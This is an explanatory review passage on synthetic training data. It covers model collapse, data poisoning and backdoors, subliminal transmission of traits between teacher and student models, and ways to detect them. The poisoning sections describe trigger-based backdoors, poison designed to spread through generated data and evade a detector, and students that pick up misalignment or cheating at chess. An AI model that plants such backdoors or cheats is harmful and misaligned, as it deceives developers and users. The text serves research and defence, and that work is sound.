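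$$\text{replacement: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\times t \qquad\qquad \text{accumulation: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

When each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulates instead, the records from generation $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total when they are added, so their noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. The sum of these fractions never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many generations there are.

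Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, so the researchers considered a third case, in which each generation trains only on newly generated data, but on as much of it as the accumulated dataset would contain. The error then grows roughly as $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, slowly but without limit.

| Generation | Replacement | Synthetic data only, growing dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
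| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. Accumulating data prevents runaway error, but the hundredth model's error is still 63% higher than the first's, despite 100 times as many records, because the synthetic records add no new information about the truth.

Experiments gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. Error on test stories rose with each generation when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when it was added to the earlier data. Training on a growing but fully synthetic dataset made the models worse, though more slowly than replacement did. Errors rose faster with a sampling temperature of 0.3 than with a temperature of 1, which supports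 the suspicion that sharpened sampling contributed to the losses in the Nature study. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment did not test the full variety of human writing.

Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. Under replacement, an autoencoder-based generator eventually produced only one face. With accumulation, its error rose much more slowly and it still produced varied faces, but it seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Some rare features can therefore disappear even when a developer keeps all the real data.

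In experiments with normal distributions, another method of density estimation and language models, *Collapse or Thrive* compared three ways of using the data. It supports the view that developers can contain model collapse through how they use the data they have.

### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data, using linear models and a simplified kind of neural network. If synthetic data makes up a fixed share $s$ of the mixture, then as the dataset grows, the error of the linear model approaches

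$$s^2 \times (\text{mismatch between the real and synthetic labels})$$

More data cannot reduce the error below this floor. Giving synthetic records less weight lowers the floor but removes it only if their weight shrinks to zero. The researchers report that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger datasets from helping. They tested the theory on a small GPT-2 model trained on children's stories. When the mismatch was large, performance generally degraded more in larger models, although in theory this can reverse once a model is big enough relative to its data.

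The floor has the same form as the term $s^2b^2$ in the earlier example of estimating a mean, so we can use that example to see when the floor matters. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1 and a shared bias of 0.2 in the synthetic values.

| Synthetic share | Error floor | Total values at which ordinary sampling error falls to the same level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000004 | 250,000 |
| 10% | 0.0004 | 2,500 |
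| 35% | 0.0049 | about 200 |

If 1% of the data is synthetic, the floor would be noticeable in a dataset of a billion values but not in one of 10,000. The result is therefore relevant to language models, which train on trillions of tokens. However, it assumes that the mismatch between synthetic and real data stays the same as the dataset grows. Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the real one, so a biased collection of human writing would cause the same floor.

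Large-scale experiments have not shown that training on generated data harms models in general. Kang and colleagues compared their results with these forecasts and found that, in a single round of training, rephrased web pages caused no degradation, although synthetic textbooks often did.

### The dispute over the term

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight. Three require an increase in a model's average error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or an increase without limit over the generations. Four concern the distribution of the output: it may lose its variance, lose or blur together whole categories, lose its tail, or include things that never occur in the real data. The eighth is a change in how much a model improves with more data, which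 Dohmatob and colleagues measured.

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the model had avoided collapse, since its error had stopped growing.

The definitions can also shift within a paper. The Nature study proves that the fitted normal distribution moves arbitrarily far from the true one on average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the tails vanish. The loss of variance can add only a limited amount to the distance.

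Schaeffer and colleagues then compared the assumptions in the literature with how companies train large models. Datasets have been growing, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third, and they combine old and new text, both real and synthetic. Under these conditions, the researchers consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic, but they regard the loss of tails as a real threat that gets too little attention. Two of them also worked on the accumulation study, so their assessment is not an independent check of its results.

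### When accumulation is not enough

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, worked out when accumulation is safe for models that generate whole records instead of only labels. Each generation adds $n$ records from the latest model, so after $t$ generations only $1/t$ of the data is real. They assume that the probability of each record changes smoothly with the model's parameters, that the data is informative about every parameter, and that all versions of the model can produce the same set of records. Then, with high probability, the error in the parameters is at most

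$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, and $C$ depends on how well behaved the model is. The number of generations does not appear in the formula. It affects only how large $n$ has to be, and that requirement grows very slowly, with powers of the logarithm of $t$. A model can therefore stay accurate even when almost none of its training data is real.

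Without these assumptions, accumulation can fail almost immediately. For any sample size, Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of models in which the first model fits the real data extremely well but the next has a fixed chance of being badly wrong, even though the training set still contains all the real data. They built these examples to show that accumulation can fail, and they believe that neural networks satisfy most of the assumptions at least approximately. Nobody has calculated $C$ for a large language model, so the theorem can't yet be used to work out how much data such a model would need.

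Under other assumptions, error can grow faster than in the regression example. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that error grows exponentially without enough real data, and proposes having the model check its own output as a substitute for real data.

### One real data point per round

Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that a single human-made data point can prevent collapse, based on a May 2026 study in Physical Review Letters. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a preprint by three of the same four researchers, had already presented the result. The result covers exponential families, a class of simple models that includes the normal distribution and the coin flip. The theorem requires a new outside data point in every round of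 training, and its definition of avoiding collapse is weak.

In each round, the program draws a large number of records from the current model, adds $m$ records from an outside source $q$, and fits the model again. It may also use a prior $p_0$, a distribution that favours some parameter values before the program sees any data. If the process settles down, the parameters $\theta$ end up wandering according to

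$$p(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta)^{2u}\; e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

where $u$ is 1 if the program uses a prior and 0 if not, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model is from the outside source. With neither a prior nor outside data, the process does not settle, and the model collapses.

A fair coin shows how weak the guarantee can be. The model has one parameter, its probability of heads, and each round adds $m$ flips of the real coin to a very large number of simulated flips. The formula then gives these results:

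| Real flips per round | Range containing the model's probability of heads 95% of the time | Number of real flips that would give the same accuracy without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 97.5% | 3 |
| 10 | 29% to 71% | 21 |
| 100 | 43% to 57% | 201 |

With one real flip per round, the model's estimate of the probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% in the long run. The model never gets permanently stuck on heads or tails, so it avoids collapse in the technical sense, but it has learned almost nothing about the coin. In this example, once the number of simulated flips is large, the model's accuracy depends only on the number of real flips in each round.

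A prior can also prevent collapse, but without outside data the final distribution depends only on the prior, not on the original records. Jangjoo and colleagues found that one common prior did not stop a model of the Poisson distribution, which describes counts, from collapsing to zero, while a small amount of outside data did. They caution that large neural networks operate under very different conditions from the models they analysed.

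### Ignoring the words a model already expects

Another proposed remedy, described by Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) in the preprint *ForTIFAI*, changes how the model learns. Parker (2026) reports in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* that the journal npj Artificial Intelligence published a study of it.

A language model normally learns from every token in its training text. Models assign higher probabilities to their own text than to other text, so the researchers treat high confidence as a sign that a token may be synthetic. Their loss function, truncated cross-entropy, ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9. Training then concentrates on less expected words, which should preserve the tail of the distribution. The cut-off needs care, because a slightly low value made the variance grow instead of shrink in a simulation with a normal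 distribution.

The researchers tested the method on versions of Llama and Gemma with about 1 billion parameters, over six stages. At each stage, they had the latest model rewrite all the text from earlier stages, then added a new portion of human text. The share of human text fell from 100% to about a sixth. They counted a model as having failed when it correctly answered fewer than 75% of questions about the first portion of text, where guessing would score 50%. Llama lasted 2.3 times as long with truncated cross-entropy as without it, according to the preprint's abstract and results, although its conclusion gives 1.7.

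Scores on broader tests are less encouraging. The table shows average scores on tests of grammar, common sense and factual recall for models trained on Wikipedia text.

| Model and loss function | Before any synthetic data | After the last stage | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | 65.9% | 59.4% | 6.5 points |
| Llama, truncated | 67.8% | 61.1% | 6.7 points |
| Gemma, standard | 67.6% | 60.6% | 7.0 points |
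| Gemma, truncated | 68.9% | 61.5% | 7.4 points |

The models trained with truncated cross-entropy scored higher at the end, but their lead had been at least as large at the start. On these tests, the method improved training in general but did not slow the decline. The evidence that it delays collapse comes mainly from the questions about the first portion of text.

### How much of the web is written by AI

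How much this matters for future language models depends partly on how much AI-written text is on the web. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated this for the Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They used Open Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, to check 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl snapshots collected between January 2021 and July 2026. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third.

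| Type of web address | First half of 2022 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| .org | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Most of the pages flagged in early 2022 were probably false alarms, since few people had access to AI writing tools then. If the detector still wrongly flags about 1% of human-written pages, the true share of AI-written pages in July 2026 would be closer to 9% than 10%, provided the detector misses few of them.

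The figure for recent pages is less certain because, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random selection. A separate study based on the Internet Archive found a similar figure of 35% for newly published material. Both figures include human writing that AI edited heavily, which may contain facts and opinions that no model would have produced on its own.

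### Models trained on the web now

Training on the web today is much closer to accumulation than to replacement. Developers can still use Common Crawl snapshots from before ChatGPT, and most pages in new snapshots appear to be human-written. The accumulation experiments added no new real data after the first generation, so in that respect they were harsher than training on the web. Live Science notes that model collapse has not occurred in any AI system in use.

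Gradual harm is more plausible. If AI-written pages share a bias, mixing them with human text dilutes the bias but does not remove it. When estimating a mean, for example, raising the synthetic share from 10% to 35% makes the squared error from a given bias about 12 times as large. Developers can limit the effect by filtering pages or giving more weight to older ones, but older pages contain nothing about recent events.

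The average share of generated pages also hides differences between subjects. Pew's study covers only English, and its figures for commercial and government sites differ by a factor of ten. For a subject or language with few human writers, generated pages could outnumber human ones even while they remain a small part of the web. A model's accuracy on that subject could then fall without a visible change in its average error. A developer would need human-written test text on that subject to detect the decline.

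## Datasets manipulated to change a model's behaviour

People can also alter training data on purpose to change how a model behaves, which researchers call data poisoning. Accidental label errors reflect the generator's mistakes, whereas an attacker chooses which behaviour to add. Attackers often try to add a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger, such as a name, in which case it does what the attacker wanted.

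### Where an attacker can interfere

A pipeline that generates training data has four weak points: the source data, the teacher model, the prompts and the filter. An attacker who poisons web pages can change the behaviour of a teacher trained on them, or alter the text that a teacher rewrites. Someone with access to the teacher can retrain it or give it hidden instructions, and someone who controls the prompts can choose which subjects the data covers.

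Filtering existing records in a biased way can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, selected pairs of answers from existing datasets to favour a liking for owls. With some of the datasets, a student model trained on the selected pairs wrote about owls more often.

A single act of tampering can affect many models because developers reuse data. A poisoned public dataset can affect every model trained on it. A poisoned teacher model can also generate several datasets, each of which can train several student models, and those students can become teachers themselves. The attacker doesn't need access to the later models, but the generated data has to carry the poison in some form.

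### How far poisoning spreads

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found that ordinary poisoning hardly spreads through generated data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on data that was 2% poisoned, then counted how many of its answers to ordinary questions contained the poisoned content. They put the share below 0.1%, though their detailed results include higher figures, up to 1.1% for a false mathematical fact.

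The poisoning does not carry over to a model trained on the poisoned model's answers, because few questions concern the poisoned subject. A model trained to praise one politician does so only when asked about that politician. Liang and colleagues found that at most 0.24% of the questions in large collections concerned the subjects they had poisoned. They argue that even a 40% poisoning rate would not help the attacker, who does not control which questions the next developer asks.

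A low percentage of poisoned examples does not make a large dataset safe, because their number matters as well as their share. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. If 0.1% of a million generated answers are poisoned, the dataset contains 1,000 poisoned answers. However, stray answers from a poisoned teacher may have much less effect than documents written to plant a backdoor.

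Liang and colleagues also tested poisoned content designed to appear in answers to unrelated questions. The table shows the share of generated answers that contained it, again with 2% of the source data poisoned.

| Attacker's aim | Ordinary poisoning, highest result | Designed to spread | Designed to spread and disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for one politician | 0.20% | 72.4% | 23.0% |
| A false mathematical fact | 1.10% | 28.7% | 14.5% |
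| Recommending one company | 0.06% | 66.1% | 58.0% |

The poison therefore became more common in the generated data than in the data that trained the teacher. Models trained on the generated data showed the unwanted behaviour about as often as the poisoned teacher did. However, with this design, several backdoors that had worked almost every time on the teacher worked only about half the time. Mixing ordinary and spreading poison avoided most of that drop.

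The researchers also built a detector that looks for sudden changes in how predictable a text is. It found 87% of the poisoned examples in the simplest version of the attack but only 29% in a disguised one, and it wrongly flagged about 14% of clean examples. At those rates, in a dataset of 10,000 examples with 200 disguised poisoned ones, it would find about 58 of the poisoned examples and wrongly flag more than 1,300 clean ones.

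### Clean data can strengthen poison

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which a poisoned dataset had little effect alone but created a backdoor once they added clean data of the same kind, which developers might expect to dilute the poisoned data.

In one experiment, researchers trained language models on 600 poisoned examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and received an American bird name from 1838 that is no longer in use. After this training, at most 10% of the models' answers to general questions from Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which users with other names received modern bird names. The share rose to 72% for Qwen3-8B and 77% for the smaller Gemma 3, but stayed low for users with other names. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers found it lenient.

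An experiment with handwritten digits produced the same pattern without a language model. The poisoned images showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. A small classifier trained on 500 of them, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, extended the rule to only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, that figure rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the larger amount of data did not cause the rise.

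Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example combines a task, such as naming birds, with the trigger. A student can link the unwanted trait to either one, and training tends to favour the task because it is the more prominent feature. The trait then does not appear in ordinary conversation, which does not involve that task. Clean examples show the task without the trait, so the student links the trait to the trigger instead. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that the student shows when it meets the trigger is

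$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values the researchers chose for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives these results:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match between tasks (*q*) | Share of the trait shown |
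|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | | 3% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

The last row shows that clean data cannot make up for too few poisoned examples. The formula does not fit every result, because Gemma 3 learned one backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

The effect also applies to harmful behaviour. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of cheating under a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that openly asks for it, hoping the model will link cheating to the request and behave well otherwise. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on such examples, then asked it unrelated questions under the same system prompt. It gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training, so a safety test of the cheating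 examples alone would have found almost nothing. When only 20% of the training examples involved cheating and the rest were the model's own honest answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the cheating prompt and was 4.5% under the ordinary one.

These experiments used two small language models and one tiny classifier. In all but one set of language-model tests, the researchers adjusted only a small part of the model, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be when a large company trains a whole model.

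### Traits passed on through numbers

The poisons so far left something visible in the data, such as an old bird name or a wrong label. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, showed that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that does not mention the trait, which they call subliminal learning. Their main experiment has four steps:

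1. Give a language model a system prompt that makes it favour owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.

The researchers then asked the student for its favourite animal in many ways. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the prompt caused no shift. Numbers from teachers that favoured other animals did not raise the rate for owls and often lowered it, so the result came from the teacher's preference, not from training on numbers alone. Short computer programs also transmitted preferences. Models from the Qwen and Gemma families showed the effect less consistently, and preferences for some animals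 did not transfer at all.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Earlier research found that training GPT-4.1 to write insecure code also made it give hostile answers on other subjects. Cloud and colleagues used such a model as a teacher and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. The student trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control students. In some answers, it called for crime and violence.

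The researchers repeated the test with the teacher's written solutions to school maths problems, keeping only solutions that were correct and showed no signs of misalignment. About 8% of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with under 1% for the controls. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) also reports that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

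### Why the base model matters

The number lists affected only student models that started from the same base model as the teacher, or a closely matched one. Lists generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but did not reliably change Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI built both from the same starting point. An ordinary hidden message about owls is therefore an unlikely explanation, since other models should have been able to learn from it too.

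Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a small training step changes the teacher's parameters by $\Delta_T$ and reduces some loss, such as the error in imitating an owl lover. On any input at all, the teacher's output then changes by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how the output responds to each parameter. A student with the same starting parameters takes a small step to imitate the teacher's output on that input. If the student minimises squared error with a learning rate η, its step is

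$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's parameters therefore never move against the teacher's change. Unless the product is zero, the student's step also reduces the loss the teacher was trained on, even if the input had nothing to do with owls.

Suppose training a teacher to love owls raises two of its parameters by 1 and 2, and the number lists it writes depend only on the first. A student that imitates the lists will raise the first parameter and leave the second alone. This copies only part of the change, but it still makes the student a little more like an owl lover. In a different model, the same parameter might do something unrelated.

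The theorem covers only a single small step and does not predict the size of the effect. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's parameters, so it does not apply to a teacher changed only by a system prompt. A separate experiment with digit classifiers supports the general idea. A student trained only on random images, copying teacher outputs that did not represent any digit, still learned to recognise handwritten digits. This worked only if the student had started with the same parameters as the teacher or had been matched to the teacher's starting behaviour.

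Some related effects do transfer between different models. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments in which a teacher model with a favourite country, religion or person answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes references to that favourite. Student models trained on these answers can acquire the preference even when their base model differs from the teacher's. Later investigations found faint clues in the text that people and language models could often identify, so the preference may transfer partly through the meaning of the text.

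### A vector in the model's activations

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation for teachers that have a system prompt. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers found that a prompt about loving cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed list, called a steering vector, to the activations. A student trained on number sequences the teacher generated learns a similar vector.

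They tested this by changing the teacher. Its numbers transmitted almost none of the preference when they removed the vector but kept the prompt, and did transmit it when they added the vector without the prompt. Across 16 animals, preferences whose vector strongly affected the original model also tended to transfer well. Preferences for four animals whose vector had no effect did not transfer at all.

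This would also explain why the effect fails between different base models. Adding a model's vector helped to predict number lists from that model's own family, but was much less reliable for lists from a different family. The signal may be faint, too. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats learning the vector as recovering it from noisy evidence, and notes that experiments usually need tens of thousands of generated examples.

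A single vector does not account for everything that students learn from a teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. The best single vector the researchers could find reached only 48.8%.

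Their other experiments tested behaviour closer to an attacker's aims. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained on numbers alone, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0% of those with male names. Another teacher cheated in a computer chess game that a player could win only by tampering with it. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

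The French and chess students learned from more than the numbers. At each position, they also received the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which a published text dataset would not normally include. These probabilities can greatly affect what a student learns. In a harder test, a student learned part of an arbitrary mathematical function from the teacher's probabilities, but only the answer format from the teacher's text.

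### What a student learns about a topic

Students do not always acquire the teacher's attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and from teachers that hated them. Asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. These students seem to have acquired the topic more than the opinion, although students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely chose them as favourites.

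The effect also appeared in generated pictures. Amjith and colleagues used the students to process the prompts for an image generator. For the prompt "A creature of the night", a student of an owl-loving teacher raised the share of owl pictures by 7.9 points, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 15 points. Students of teachers that favoured a colour or an art style had almost no effect on the pictures.

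### Faithful paraphrases

Developers rarely train models on number lists, but they rewrite ordinary text on a huge scale. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a teacher model can pass on a preference when it only rewords sentences that someone else wrote. They told GPT-4.1 nano to paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals while preserving their meaning. In one condition, a system prompt also gave it a preference for a particular animal. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to the animal.

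They then trained each student on 10,000 paraphrases. The table shows how much more often these students named the animal than students whose teacher didn't have the preference.

| Animal | Paraphrases of unrelated sentences | Paraphrases of hostile sentences about the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | |
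| Elephant | +2.6 points | |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | |

In the second column, the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that called dolphins vicious or ugly, and its students still came to prefer dolphins. Frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain this, because students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences named dolphins 34.4% of the time, close to the untrained model's 31.8%.

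A second check found softened or reversed criticism in fewer than 0.5% of the accepted hostile paraphrases. No human reviewers independently checked the paraphrases, so slight differences in meaning may remain. The study also used the same model as teacher and student throughout, tested hostile sentences only for the two animals with the strongest effects, and did not examine harmful traits.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

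Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of one training technique. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to adjust a large model. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning changes all 16.8 million.

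Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 number lists at many ranks. Transfer was weak at low ranks, strongest in the middle and weak again at high ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, the transfer disappeared. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that AI agents investigating the subject found the same rise and fall.

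Feng and colleagues reproduced the pattern and traced it to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the transfer of the preference weakened steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

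Training on 500,000 different lists removed most of the remaining difference. Students at every rank Feng and colleagues tried acquired the preference strongly, as did the fully fine-tuned student. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect. The researchers suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset, while a larger dataset pushes it towards a simpler solution that reproduces the teacher's general tendencies. Low ranks and penalties on large changes also favour simple solutions, and both strengthened the transfer.

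LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, though it can make the effect appear with far less data. Clarke and colleagues also saw a hidden trait transfer to Gemma 3 under full fine-tuning, although it faded later in training in most runs. Studies also disagree about whether the effect depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes. Blank and colleagues concluded that it needs an optimiser that adapts its steps to each parameter, but Feng and colleagues obtained it with one that doesn't, using 100,000 different lists and a much higher learning rate.

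Another of Nief and colleagues' findings, that a trait's appearance can depend on the system prompt, has held up better. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. A test with the wrong prompt can therefore miss a trait that appears in normal use.

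### Testing a suspicious dataset

Reading a dataset is not a reliable way to detect the traits it can pass to a model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report that they inspected many examples by hand and found no sign of the traits. Language models that they asked to detect the traits did not do so reliably either.

A developer could instead train a small test model on the dataset and question it, but this test can mislead if the real training works differently. Clarke and colleagues generated 5,000 number lists with a teacher that always answered in German, and each request for numbers mentioned the name Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists with other names or none, the student answered prompts that mentioned Michael in German 72% of the time. Testing the 5,000 lists alone would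 therefore have missed this behaviour.

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour, regardless of what the example appears to say. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three models, each with three animal preferences. The best method, EK-FAC, worked well in some cases. For a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5, the 30% of number lists it ranked highest transmitted as much of the preference as the whole dataset. Its rankings were much less informative for elephants in the same model. When applied to whole lists, it was almost no help for most preferences in another model, OLMo 3.

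The signal seems to be in a small fraction of the tokens. Earlier work had identified "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Ignoring individual tokens during training generally worked better than removing whole lists, and selecting divergence tokens usually worked better than selecting tokens with any of the attribution methods. But finding divergence tokens requires comparable teachers with other preferences, and using the attribution methods requires examples of the suspected behaviour, so neither approach suits a developer who doesn't know what to look for.

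Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, developed a method that does not require knowing the trait. A developer collects several datasets from the same teacher, such as number lists, maths solutions and news summaries, and trains a copy of the base model on each. The skills learned should differ from one dataset to the next, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change every copy in much the same way. The method looks for the most consistent change:

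$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the parameters, and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Suppose the change linked to the trait averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the change linked to a skill averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The skill dominates the plain average. If the two vary independently, dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill, so the trait now dominates.

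Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences in Qwen2.5, using ten kinds of generated data. They estimated the common change from nine kinds and removed it from a model trained on the tenth. This suppressed the preference with little or no loss of performance on the task. When they instead exaggerated the change several times over, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could identify the hidden trait.

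The method always returns some common change, even when no hidden trait exists, so a person has to check what that change does. It also needs several datasets from one teacher, which someone who downloads a single dataset will not have. The experiments covered only one model and animal preferences that were always active. The method assumes that the trait is consistent across datasets, but a backdoor might affect some datasets more than others.

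Amjith and colleagues' method can work from a single trained student. It compares the changes in the student's weights with the model's internal representations of words to find the words those changes favour. The method identified the trait of nearly every student they tested, including students whose preference did not appear in generated images. All of those traits can be named in a word or two, for example an otter, a colour or an art style. A tendency to cheat at chess may be harder to recognise from a list of words.

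## Invented datasets passed off as real

Someone who passes off invented data as real wants people to believe something, such as that an operation works or that a program can predict strokes, whereas an attacker who poisons training data wants to change how a model behaves. A model trained on invented data can also mislead people, because its developers and users think it was trained on data from real patients.

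### Synthetic or fabricated

*Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* (Bradshaw and Payne, 2021) defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. The definition excludes documented uses of artificial data, such as simulations and estimates that fill in missing values. The same file can therefore be synthetic or fabricated, depending on how it is described. For example, a table of 6,000 invented surgical patients is a synthetic dataset if it is documented as the output of a language model, but a fabricated one if a paper describes the rows as people who had surgery at a hospital.

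The person who makes the false claim may not have created the data. A teacher could generate a practice file and upload it without a description, and a researcher could later present it as hospital records. The numbers would be the same if the teacher had made the false claim, so examining them cannot show who made it.

### Why invented data looks like evidence

Suppose someone wants to show that one operation gives better vision than another. They invent 150 patients for each operation and make the average results differ by half a standard deviation. The usual test divides this difference by its standard error:

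$$z = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{150}+\frac{1}{150}}} \approx 4.3$$

This would be strong evidence in a real trial, because if the operations were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 trials. But the calculation is valid only if the records come from real patients. With invented patients, it measures only the difference that their inventor chose, and the inventor could raise *z* to 6.1 simply by making up twice as many in the same proportions.

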